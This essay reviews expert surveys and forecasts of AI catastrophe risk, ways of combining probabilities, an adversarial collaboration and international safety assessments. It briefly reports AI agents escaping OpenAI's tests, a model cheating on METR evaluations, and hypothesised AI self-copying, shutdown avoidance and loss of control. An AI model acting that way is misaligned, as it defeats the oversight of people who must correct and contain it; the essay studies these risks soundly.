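Suppose two experts each answer ten test questions. For the first expert, five true values fall in each of the two middle bands, which gives a calibration score of about 0.55. For the second, three true values fall below the expert's range, two fall in each middle band and three fall above the range, which gives a score of about 0.002. If their ranges are equally narrow, the first expert gets about 300 times the weight of the second.

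None of the studies described below weights its experts this way. Test questions have to resemble the real question, and suitable ones are much easier to find for next year's benchmark scores than for an unprecedented disaster.

### The MIT Delphi study

The MIT survey, whose definition of catastrophe is compared with the legal ones above, was a Delphi study reported in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by Saeri, Graham and colleagues. In September 2025, experts chose the areas they knew from a list of 24 AI risks. For each, they distributed 100 points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was within five years. They did this once for "business as usual" and once for a scenario with pragmatic, cost-effective mitigations. In October and November, they saw the group's answers and reasons and could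 change their own answers. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

Under business as usual, the average probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With mitigations, the average stayed above 10% for five risks and above 5% for all 24.

| Risk | Experts who claimed expertise | Business as usual (95% interval) | With mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
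| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralization | 80 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| AI misalignment | 125 | About 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
| False information | 71 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | Between 5% and 10% |
| Environmental harm | 34 | At least 10% | 12% |
| Inequality and unemployment | 66 | At least 10% | 11% |

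These risks overlap. If an AI system helped someone make a bioweapon, the disaster could count under both of the first two rows, and competition between developers is a cause of disasters rather than a separate kind of disaster. The probability of at least one catastrophe is therefore unknown. With 18 risks at 10% each, it would be 85% if the risks were independent and 10% if they always occurred together. The experts did not estimate this combined probability, and *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* warns readers not to infer it.

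The sample probably leans towards experts who are concerned about AI risk. The researchers invited 826 people directly or through colleagues' nominations, and 163 (20%) took part. The other 109 or so, about 40% of the panel, must have come through a public form or professional networks, so their response rate can't be calculated. Experts also rated only the areas they had chosen, and people often specialise in a risk because they think it is serious. Among those who gave their details, 79% were from Europe or North America and only nine worked at frontier AI companies.

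The 95% intervals in the table show how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts. The experts' individual estimates varied much more than these intervals. If all 120 people who claimed expertise in dangerous capabilities rated that risk, the width of the interval implies a standard deviation of about 27 percentage points, which is larger than the average itself. In a hypothetical panel where 20 of 100 experts say 75% and the other 80 say 8%, the average is 21.4% and the standard deviation is again about 27 points, but the median is 8%, below the 10% mark. Saeri and colleagues confirm that the experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe.

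The study set a strict test of consensus for questions about who is vulnerable and who is responsible, but none for severity. The finding about 18 risks is therefore an average rather than a consensus. The experts came much closer to agreement on responsibility, reaching consensus for most risks that developers of general-purpose AI should bear a high or primary share of it.

The scale also makes the averages hard to interpret. Its example of catastrophic damage to infrastructure was several countries without power. The blackout of April 2025 in Spain and Portugal would arguably have qualified if AI had caused it, although few people would equate it with a million deaths. The highest level for financial loss started at $100 billion and the one below ended at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion fit neither. The researchers had raised the catastrophic threshold from $10 billion after a pilot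 with six experts, because some existing risks already cost more than that each year.

Every risk stayed above 5%, including toxic content and the devaluation of human creativity, which may also reflect how the estimates were collected. People who divide points among boxes tend to put a few in each, even in boxes they consider very unlikely. Someone with no opinion might put 20 points in each of five boxes. This may have raised the lowest estimates more than the highest ones, so the ranking of risks is more reliable than the percentages.

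The study gives little guidance on any particular law, because its description of pragmatic mitigations was deliberately brief and experts may have imagined quite different policies. MIT tells policymakers in its summary that a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would be "intolerable" under most risk frameworks. Those frameworks usually apply to measured or modelled risks, such as the failure of a dam. Saeri and colleagues describe their numbers as a summary of expert belief rather than calibrated frequencies.

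### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel and tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies forecasting methods, regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Wave 2* (2025) reports that 277 experts answered one early round, including 97 research staff at policy think tanks and 63 computer scientists. "Expert" therefore covers a broader group here than in a survey of AI researchers.

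The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the panel's forecasts from May and June 2026. The panel estimated the probability that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. Experts and superforecasters both gave a 25% chance that such an event, if it happens, would come by 2031. For the median expert, this implies a probability of about 16% by 2031 (0.62 × 0.25).

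The MIT panel's average for weapons and cyberattacks alone was higher, at 21% by 2030, even though its threshold was a million deaths rather than 50. This may be partly because its definition also included intangible harms, and because a few very high answers raise an average more than a median. Still, the comparison is a good reason not to take either number literally.

A second question set a much higher bar, the death of more than 10% of the world's population within five years because of AI. The median expert gave these probabilities:

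| Pace of AI progress to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (AI is a capable assistant) | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid (AI matches or surpasses the best humans) | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute summarises the difference as a fivefold increase, which fits the two later dates, but the increase by 2030 is more than twelvefold. Splitting the question this way lets readers use the experts' conditional estimates even if they disagree with the experts about the pace of progress.

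The institute's earlier tournament used the same threshold. It ran from June to October 2022, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Its lead researcher explains in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that participants forecast catastrophe (the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years) separately from extinction. The 169 participants included 80 superforecasters. The median superforecaster gave AI a 2.1% chance of causing such a catastrophe by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 12%. For 2030, the medians were 0.01% and 0.35%.

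The experts' answers in 2026 (2% to 10% by 2100) are roughly the same as the earlier ones, although AI had advanced a great deal and the panel was different. In 2022, superforecasters were less worried than experts about mass death, but in 2026 they were slightly more likely than experts to expect an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The groups may therefore disagree less about whether AI will do serious harm than about whether that harm could become extreme.

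A median also leaves out a lot of uncertainty. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts to disagreement between experts and about half to each expert's own uncertainty.

### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, has run the best-known series of surveys. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) gives the results for 2,778 researchers who had published at leading venues. Random subgroups answered different versions of the main question. In one subgroup, the median estimate was a 5% chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. In another, the median was a 10% chance that this would happen because humans could not control advanced AI. The second outcome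 is one way for the first to happen, so it can't be more likely than the first. The researchers evidently had no settled number in mind and responded partly to the wording.

AI Impacts' *FAQ* argues that critics misunderstand the method and underrate its robustness. It also says that the group surveyed researchers again in 2024. The results came out in September 2026, two years after the opinions were collected.

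For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses. About 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of them agreed with both statements. Holding both views is reasonable, because a risk can be overstated and still deserve attention.

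Field also compares professions. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 1.57 on whether catastrophic risks are overstated, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. The survey is weak evidence about safety researchers as a group, because most of those who answered had taken part in the same fellowship and there were probably only seven of them, since every average for the group is a multiple of one-seventh.

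A larger survey seems to contradict all of these. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, analysed 4,260 responses from June and July 2024. They asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted the written answers into categories. About 3% named existential risk. The most common answers were malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and the impact on jobs (7%).

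The 3% figure is the share of researchers who put existential risk first. It doesn't measure how many think an existential catastrophe is possible, or how likely they think it is. A researcher who believes AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction this century could still worry most about fake news, which is already here. The categories also affect the result. "Alignment and control", "advanced AI" and "disempowerment" were separate from existential risk, and adding them would raise the total to at most about 10%. A researcher who worried most about terrorists using AI to make a pathogen could have been counted under malicious use.

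Even so, the survey is useful evidence that catastrophe is not the main concern of most AI researchers. Its sample is large, but self-selection is a problem here too. The reported response rate of 7.6% matches the share of invitees who started the survey, and only 5.3% completed it.

### Why the results look contradictory

| Study | Who answered | What they estimated or chose | Time frame | Result |
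|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saeri and colleagues | Specialists in each risk | A million deaths, $100 billion in loss or comparable harm, for each risk | To 2030 | At least 10% for 18 of 24 risks (averages) |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Experts in several fields | 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | To 2050 | 62% (median) |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Experts in several fields | Death of more than 10% of humanity | To 2100 | 2% to 10%, depending on progress (medians) |
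| AI Impacts, 2023 | Published AI researchers | Extinction or permanent loss of human power | None stated in the main version | 5% (median) |
| Field | Mostly academic AI researchers | Whether researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | None | 77% agree |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | Published AI researchers | The one thing that worries them most | None | 3% name existential risk |

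One person's answers could fit every row. She might think it likely that AI will contribute to an accident with 50 deaths by 2050, give extinction a 5% chance, agree that her colleagues should be concerned, and name misinformation as her greatest worry. The percentages in the first four rows are probabilities, while those in the last two are shares of people. It would therefore be wrong to report that "only 3% of researchers fear extinction" or that "researchers see a 77% risk".

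The time frame alone can account for large differences between estimates. At a constant annual rate, a 10% chance by 2100 is about 0.14% a year, or roughly 0.6% over four years. The institute's experts gave 1% by 2030 in the same scenario, so their short-term and long-term answers are close to consistent.

Differences between the groups surveyed are harder to remove than differences in question wording, because nobody knows which group is right. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes a smaller project in which concerned experts put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and sceptics put it at 0.12%. Both groups answered the same question, so wording cannot explain why the first figure is more than 160 times the second.

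### Combining five estimates

Someone who wants one number from a divided panel has to choose how to combine the answers. Suppose five experts estimate the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1%, 1%, 2%, 10% and 40%.

The median is the middle answer, 2%. The arithmetic mean is the sum divided by five, or 10.6%. The 40% answer alone contributes 8 of those 10.6 percentage points.

For the geometric mean of odds, each probability p is converted to odds, p / (1 − p). The five odds are about 0.0010, 0.0101, 0.0204, 0.1111 and 0.6667. The fifth root of their product is 0.0273, which converts back to a probability of 0.0273 / 1.0273, or about 2.7%.

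The methods differ in how sensitive they are to extreme answers. If the most worried expert lowers their estimate from 40% to 20%, the mean falls from 10.6% to 6.6%, the geometric mean falls from 2.7% to 2.2%, and the median stays the same. If the least worried expert instead lowers theirs from 0.1% to 0.001%, the mean hardly changes, but the geometric mean falls from 2.7% to 1.1%. A single answer of zero would make the geometric mean zero, whatever the other four experts answered.

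The arithmetic mean is appropriate if exactly one of the five experts is right and each is equally likely to be that expert. The geometric mean makes more sense if all five are making noisy estimates of the same quantity and tend to be wrong by a multiple, such as three times too high or too low. The median is the least affected by one careless or strategic answer, but it doesn't reflect how high the higher estimates are. Since nobody knows which description fits AI risk, a regulator should see all five answers as well as any summary of them.

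### The forecasters' record

Forecasters have often underestimated AI progress. In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2060. In its 2023 survey, that date moved up to 2047. The Forecasting Research Institute later scored short-term questions from its 2022 tournament. On one of them, superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given 8.6%. AI systems from two companies reached that level in July 2025.

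One surprise proves little, since events with a 2.3% chance sometimes happen. But forecasts of several AI benchmarks from the same tournament were also too low, and superforecasters missed by more than the experts. The Forecasting Research Institute now asks its panel some questions more than once. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) repeated a question from the first round in 2025, which makes it possible to see how opinion has changed.

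Underestimating progress lowers a risk estimate by an amount that can be calculated. The median experts' figures for 2100 are 10% with rapid progress and 2% with slow progress. If these are treated as the only two possibilities, someone who thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance should put the risk at 3.6%. If they raise that chance to 50% because of the record of underestimated progress, the risk becomes 6%.

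The two conditional figures are much harder to check. A good forecaster of benchmark scores understands how fast AI improves, but may know little about whether a very capable system would escape control or how governments would respond. In the tournament, the institute found no clear relationship between accuracy on short-term questions and beliefs about long-term risk, so choosing the most accurate participants would not have resolved the disagreement.

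Waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens would not settle whose forecast is more accurate either. If one forecaster gives a catastrophe a 0.1% chance each year and another gives it 1%, a century without a catastrophe would favour the first forecaster by a factor of only about 2.5.

Forecasts on narrower questions can be checked sooner. The institute's median expert expects losses from cybercrime reported to the FBI to reach $25 billion in 2026 if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. The outcome of such forecasts also depends on the exact wording of the question. The panel gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On June 12, 2026, days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The forecast remained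 open because it covered only initial releases, and Anthropic had already released both models.

### Are the probabilities good enough for policy?

In a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor considered three ways to justify a probability. The first is to use past frequencies, but there are no past cases of human extinction by AI to count. The second is to use a theory, as astronomers do when they calculate the chance of an asteroid impact from the known behaviour of asteroids, but no comparable theory exists for AI. The third is personal judgement, which they consider little more than a feeling expressed as a number.

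Narayanan and Kapoor add that forecasters' skill on ordinary questions may not carry over to very rare events, and that selection may bias the estimates upward, since people who believe AI is dangerous are more likely to study its dangers. They also argue that a state that restricts what people may do owes them reasons they can examine, and that a number without a derivation is not such a reason. They therefore recommend policies that would be worthwhile across a wide range of risk estimates, including very low ones.

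O'Donovan and colleagues object to probability surveys for a different reason. They argue that asking researchers to predict a catastrophe treats them as if they had privileged knowledge of the future and hides how diverse and uncertain their views are.

Defenders of the estimates reply that regulators rely on probabilities even when they don't write them down. Someone who rejects a safeguard as too expensive has acted as if the risk were below some level, and stating that level lets others challenge it. Defenders also point out that unreliable estimates can be too low as easily as too high, so doubts about a 5% estimate are not a reason to act as if the risk were zero. They add that a probability can be more than a feeling if the forecaster breaks it into steps, as risk modellers do, because other people can then test some of the steps.

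The strength of these replies depends on the decision. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, and a safeguard costing $1 billion would halve its probability. The safeguard is worth its cost if half the probability times $1 trillion exceeds $1 billion, which means the probability must be above 0.2%. Four of the five experts in the earlier example gave a higher figure, and all three ways of combining their answers also produce one. The regulator can therefore adopt the safeguard without knowing who is right, and this is the kind of policy Narayanan and Kapoor favour.

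If the safeguard costs $50 billion, the probability has to be above 10% to justify it. The arithmetic mean of 10.6% meets that condition, but the median and the geometric mean do not. The decision would then depend on the choice of average and on one expert's answer of 40%, so the objection is much harder to dismiss.

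## Why experts disagree, and how agreement can be built

If one expert puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 40% and another puts it at 0.1%, and a decision depends on which is closer to the truth, the regulator needs to know why they differ. The experts may disagree about what present AI systems can do, what will happen in future, how technology and institutions generally behave, or how much risk is tolerable. Evidence can settle many disputes about present systems, but experiments cannot determine how much risk a society should accept.

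### What evidence can settle

Testers can find out whether a model can complete AISI's 32-step simulated attack by running the test many times. But the result settles a disagreement between experts only if both sides have accepted the test's rules. For example, METR's estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon varied so much depending on how it treated cheating that two experts could cite the same runs to support opposite conclusions.

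Disagreements about forecasts shrink as the forecast dates arrive, but for forecasts about 2100 that will be long after regulators have had to decide.

Background views are harder to change. These are general expectations, for example that new technology spreads slowly, or that companies under competitive pressure neglect safety. They also affect how people interpret new evidence. Slides published by the American Society for Nutrition (2022) cite several studies in which scientists' prior beliefs influenced how they judged research, including their own.

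In Field's small survey, AI researchers' beliefs formed two clusters. One group expected future AI systems to be tools without goals of their own, and tended to think that people could always switch them off and that catastrophic risks are overstated. The other expected advanced systems to develop a drive for self-preservation, and thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

The least worried respondents were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety. About 63% of all respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. This is the hypothesis that AI systems with very different goals would pursue the same intermediate ones, such as gaining resources and avoiding shutdown. Field concludes that safety researchers should explain such concepts better. That may help, but the correlation could also exist because people who already worry about AI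 read more about its dangers.

People who agree about the size of a risk can still disagree about what to do because their values differ. Two officials may agree that a product has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, and one may still want to ban it while the other wants to allow it for its benefits. Researchers can tell them what would be lost under a ban and who would bear the risk, but people who answer to the public should make the choice.

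### Eight weeks of argument

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together, and ideally agree in advance on what data would change each side's mind. The Forecasting Research Institute organised one on AI risk in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, examines whether people disagreed because they had never properly considered the other side's arguments.

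The participants were 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, and all 11 had put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the institute's earlier tournament. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, recommended many of them.

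Participants debated on an online forum. Every two weeks, they also had a video call with someone from the other group, in which each had to summarise the other's views. They looked for "cruxes", events that would change their estimates of the risk and whose outcome would be known by 2030. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

| Chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Start | End |
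|---|---|---|
| Sceptics, median | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Sceptics, range | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned, median | 25% | 20% |
| Concerned, range | 4% to 65% | 2.4% to 55% |

The gap between the two groups' medians narrowed from about 25 percentage points to 20, but the least worried member of the concerned group still gave a higher estimate than the most worried sceptic. Argument explains only part of the change, since three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4.

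Misunderstanding does not seem to be the main cause of the disagreement. By the end, each group could state the other's best arguments in much the same terms as the other group did. The sceptics had also read material on AI risk that Open Philanthropy staff recommended, and most had questioned experts on the subject, yet their median estimate barely moved. This is evidence that unfamiliarity does not explain most scepticism, although 22 people selected for their strong disagreement cannot represent the whole field.

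The participants and organisers proposed about 250 possible cruxes, and the table shows the median answers for five. "Risk" is the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100, first if the event happens and then if it does not. Rosenberg and colleagues asked for the first figure and calculated the second.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance of event | Concerned: risk if it happens, if not | Sceptics: chance of event | Sceptics: risk if it happens, if not |
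|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers find that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25%, 23% | 1% | 1%, 0.1% |
| Respected alignment researchers change their views on AI risk | 20% | 6%, 32% | 3% | 0.1%, 0.1% |
| Superforecasters change their views on AI risk | 30% | 28%, 17% | 5% | 1%, 0.02% |
| Major powers go to war | 11.5% | 40%, 19% | 2% | 0.2%, 0.12% |
| The government requires tests before release | 80% | 21%, 21% | 10% | 0.1%, 0.1% |

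The question about copying and shutdown was the best crux for bringing the groups together, but learning the answer would on average reduce the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

Probability theory partly explains why the expected change is so small. A consistent forecaster's estimate today equals the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. A firm sceptic must therefore think they are unlikely to see evidence that would persuade them. For example, someone whose estimate is 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance to a discovery that would raise it to 1%, because 10% of 1% is 0.1%.

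The row on required tests shows no change in either group's estimate, but participants may still have thought testing would help. A testing law might reduce the risk, but its passage might also be a sign that AI had become more dangerous. The question asked for the combined effect, so the two could cancel out.

Sceptics generally found theoretical arguments unconvincing but said that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would change their minds. The agents that escaped from OpenAI's tests in July 2026 came closer to such a demonstration than anything available in 2023, although their attack did not show that a model can copy itself and resist being shut down. Asking the same 22 people again would show whether their views have changed as they predicted.

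Much of the remaining disagreement concerned timing and background views. Both groups thought it very likely that AI would outperform people at almost all economically relevant mental work by 2100 (90% for the median sceptic, 88% for the median concerned participant). But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. The two groups gave similar chances (40% for the concerned group, 30% for the sceptics) of a very bad outcome, such as extinction or a collapse in human wellbeing, within the next thousand years.

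According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. The concerned group also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with many steps. A reader who commented on the institute's summary suggested that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to rely on theory, so the group may not favour such arguments in general.

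Adversarial collaborations in other fields have had mixed results too. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of participating scholars reported that someone had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change and 41% said it was complicated. Scholars rarely gave up their original theory but often learned more about when it applied. A regulator who organises such a project should probably expect a clearer list of disputed questions rather than a shared probability estimate.

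For each group, one of the most informative cruxes was whether people it trusted would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mainly because a change of mind among careful peers would suggest that those peers had learned something new. If so, a joint statement by respected people from several camps could shift opinion more than another round of argument.

### Three international assessments

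Scientific assessments try to produce such joint statements. The largest on this subject is the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. According to the IISD, a research institute on sustainable development, governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain asked for the series, and the UK government commissioned this edition.

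A team of just over 30 people wrote the text, and more than 100 experts contributed. Outside specialists reviewed early drafts. A combined draft then went to senior researchers, civil society groups, an advisory panel of government nominees, and companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. The writers considered the comments but had full discretion over the content, so no company or government could veto a finding.

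According to Bengio and colleagues, the panel has members nominated by 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the United Nations. The 29 countries include China but not the United States, although several of the writers work at American universities and many leading developers are American. Nominating a panel member gives a government a contact who knows the evidence, but it does not commit the government to the conclusions.

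The contributors include people who disagree publicly. Sayash Kapoor, a member of the writing group, and Arvind Narayanan, a senior adviser, argued that probabilities of extinction are too unreliable for policy. Malcolm Murray, a chapter lead, develops risk models that calculate probabilities of harm from AI. They could work on the same text partly because a disclaimer says the text does not necessarily represent any individual contributor's views.

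Where experts disagree, the summary describes the competing positions. For example, some economists expect new jobs to offset those lost to AI, while others expect large falls in employment and wages. For AI progress up to 2030, the summary uses four OECD scenarios, ranging from stagnation to acceleration. It expresses confidence in ordinary words such as "plausible" and "uncertain", which are easy to read but do not show how many contributors hold each view or how sure they are.

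Bengio and colleagues make no policy recommendations, so people with different values can endorse the same account of the evidence. But it is hard to keep describing evidence separate from recommending policy. For example, they say that layering several safeguards makes AI systems more robust, and the IISD reported this as a recommendation. For a reader who already wants more robust systems, that claim is nearly the same as a recommendation to layer safeguards.

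In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Casper and Mindermann (2026) sought agreement on the narrower question of which safety problems researchers should work on. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff from American and Chinese developers and from government safety institutes. They agreed on four areas: assessing risk, building trustworthy systems, controlling systems in use, and making society more resilient when prevention fails. Their priorities include defining practical thresholds for unacceptable risk and studying how much AI helps would-be attackers.

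This agreement was easier to reach because it required little of anyone. Casper and Mindermann say that sharing a research agenda often benefits every party with little or no loss of competitive advantage. A company can support research into thresholds without accepting a threshold that would delay its next product. A regulator can still use the document to ask why a developer neglects work that its own staff helped identify as urgent. Casper and Mindermann also say that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives to use them.

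The United Nations has separated evidence from policy more formally. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel to assess the evidence and a Global Dialogue where governments discuss policy, according to Fudan University. The United Nations says the panel's 40 members serve in a personal capacity, independent of any government or company. The panel published its *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) in July 2026, days before the first Dialogue met in Geneva.

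Mila, the AI institute that Bengio founded, reports that the co-chairs described the document as a common baseline for all governments, including those of countries that do not develop advanced AI. The document's main warning was that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities, according to the IISD. At the launch, the Secretary-General told governments, "Do not wait" (United Nations, 2026). The warning is a claim about the evidence, but to get from it to his advice, governments must also judge the consequences of delay.

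These three texts share contributors, so they are not independent confirmations. Bengio chairs the first assessment, sits on the steering committee of the second and co-chairs the panel behind the third. Stephen Casper and Sören Mindermann, lead writers in Singapore, also worked on Bengio's report. This overlap makes the texts more consistent, but it also means that the same blind spot could affect all three.

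### How far the climate panel is a model

The obvious precedent is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which the United Nations' environmental and meteorological agencies founded in 1988. Its authors assess published research, experts and governments review the drafts, and government delegates then approve the summary for policymakers line by line. Approval is slow and can weaken the wording, but participating governments cannot easily claim afterwards that the findings surprised them. None of the AI assessments described here went through line-by-line approval.

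The climate panel also uses a fixed vocabulary, in which "likely" means a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" means at least 90%. Authors separately rate their confidence in a finding, from very low to very high, based on the strength of the evidence and how far experts agree. Readers can therefore compare findings from different chapters and years.

That vocabulary lets readers follow how agreement grew. In 1995 the panel found a "discernible" human influence on the climate. In 2001 it judged that greenhouse gases had likely caused most of the recent warming. It raised this to "very likely" in 2007 and "extremely likely" in 2013, and in 2021 it called human influence on warming "unequivocal". Over those 26 years, temperature records grew longer and models improved.

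AI assessors are in a weaker position than climate scientists, who share a physical theory and measure the same atmosphere. No theory predicts what an AI model will be able to do or try to do. Much climate data is public, but developers hold a large share of the evidence about their own models, including training records and most incident logs. A percentage attached to a claim about loss of control would also depend far more on expert judgement than one attached to a claim about past warming, so borrowing the vocabulary of climate assessments could make weak evidence look strong. The confidence scale, which separates the strength of evidence from the degree of agreement, would transfer better.

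An AI panel probably also needs to report more often than climate panels, whose assessments appear every five to seven years. It should publish a yearly report and short updates after major events. Bengio and colleagues used evidence published before December 2025 and concluded that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss-of-control scenarios, which they define as those where nobody has a clear path to regaining control. The July 2026 escape does not meet that definition, because the agents were stopped. But it happened only five months after their report was published, and it is the sort of event that should prompt assessors to review the conclusion.

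### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evidence dilemma" for the choice governments face because of this pace. Acting early may entrench rules that do not work or do harm, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed to serious damage.

Regulators take a risk whether they rely on current benchmarks or wait for a definitive trial. A regulator who had tied a rule to Cybench scores in October 2025 would have needed a new test within nine months, because the benchmark was saturated by then. The models in the laboratory trial with novices were already out of date when the results appeared, so a regulator who insists on a trial of the current model may never get one.

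*A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), by Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, argues that rules requiring major commitments from society should rest on strong evidence of marginal risk, meaning the danger a model adds to what people can already do with search engines and other existing tools. Without such evidence, the paper warns, lawmakers may burden useful research, favour large companies that can afford to comply, and neglect harms that are already happening. To obtain it, the paper calls for more transparency from developers, better monitoring of harm after release and more research on defences.

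*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) applied similar principles to legislation. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier AI safety bill and asked a group of experts for advice. They favoured basing policy on evidence, including simulations, modelling and historical experience as well as harm that has already occurred. They recommended transparency, third-party checks, whistleblower protection and reporting of adverse events. They also warned that if the people who fear extreme risks turn out to be right, failing to act would be very harmful.

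In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell object that a high standard of proof is not neutral. Companies choose what to disclose, and researchers find it easier to study familiar, easily measured harms. Evidence about new, diffuse or extreme risks therefore accumulates more slowly, even if those risks are just as serious. Many AI researchers also have financial or professional ties to the industry. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies used demands for more proof to delay regulation while evidence against their products grew.

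They propose that the first regulations should aim to produce evidence. They list 15 goals for such rules, including model registration, independent risk assessment, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. They argue that a duty to document and disclose needs much less justification than a ban, because it costs less and helps to show whether stronger rules are necessary.

The two sides agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Both want more disclosure, outside scrutiny and reporting of harm, and Bommasani and Casper both belong to the writing group for Bengio's report. The two sides differ mainly over what a government should do while evidence is missing. Bommasani and colleagues emphasise the danger of committing to the wrong rule, while Casper and colleagues emphasise the danger that missing evidence will become a permanent excuse for not acting.

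Whether to regulate now or wait depends largely on whether anyone would use the delay to learn, and whether a government can withdraw a rule. Suppose a safeguard costs $2 billion a year, and there is a 20% chance that the danger is real, in which case the safeguard prevents $10 billion of harm a year. Over ten years, adopting it permanently has an expected net benefit of zero, because a 20% chance of gaining $80 billion balances an 80% chance of losing $20 billion. If a one-year study would settle the question, waiting for the result and adopting the safeguard only if the danger is real has an expected net benefit of $14.4 billion. Adopting it now and repealing it if the study finds no danger has the same expected net benefit.

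With these numbers, waiting gains nothing unless the study is done. Adopting the safeguard at once would be better if the danger were more likely than 20% or the harm in the first year could not be undone, while waiting would be better if the rule were hard to repeal. This supports the position of Casper and colleagues on disclosure and reporting, which produce evidence and are fairly easy to change. The higher standard that Bommasani and colleagues favour makes more sense for costly rules that are hard to reverse.

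### Agreeing on conditions

People who disagree about a probability may still agree on what they would do if a particular result appeared. In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Holden Karnofsky proposes such agreements. For example, if a model could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction, its developer would have to ensure that users cannot easily obtain that help. Someone who expects this capability next year and someone who doubts it will ever arrive can both support the rule. Bommasani and colleagues also recommend that policymakers set out in advance how they would respond to possible conditions. Some developers have adopted such commitments themselves.

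Suppose one expert thinks there is a 50% chance that a new model gives real help to attackers, and another thinks the chance is 2%. They agree that restricting access is justified if the chance exceeds 20%, so at present only the first wants restrictions. They then choose a test that detects real help 90% of the time and gives a false alarm for 5% of harmless models.

| Expert's starting estimate | After a positive result | After a negative result |
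|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 10% |
| 2% | 27% | 0.2% |

Both experts support restrictions if the result is positive, and neither does if it is negative. Their probability estimates still differ widely, but the difference no longer affects the decision.

Agreement depends heavily on the test's accuracy. If the test gave false alarms for 30% of harmless models, a positive result would raise the second expert's estimate only to about 6%, and the two would still disagree about what to do. They also had to agree beforehand on the 20% threshold for restrictions, which is a question of values. If the second expert thought restrictions were justified only above 50%, even the better test would not produce agreement.

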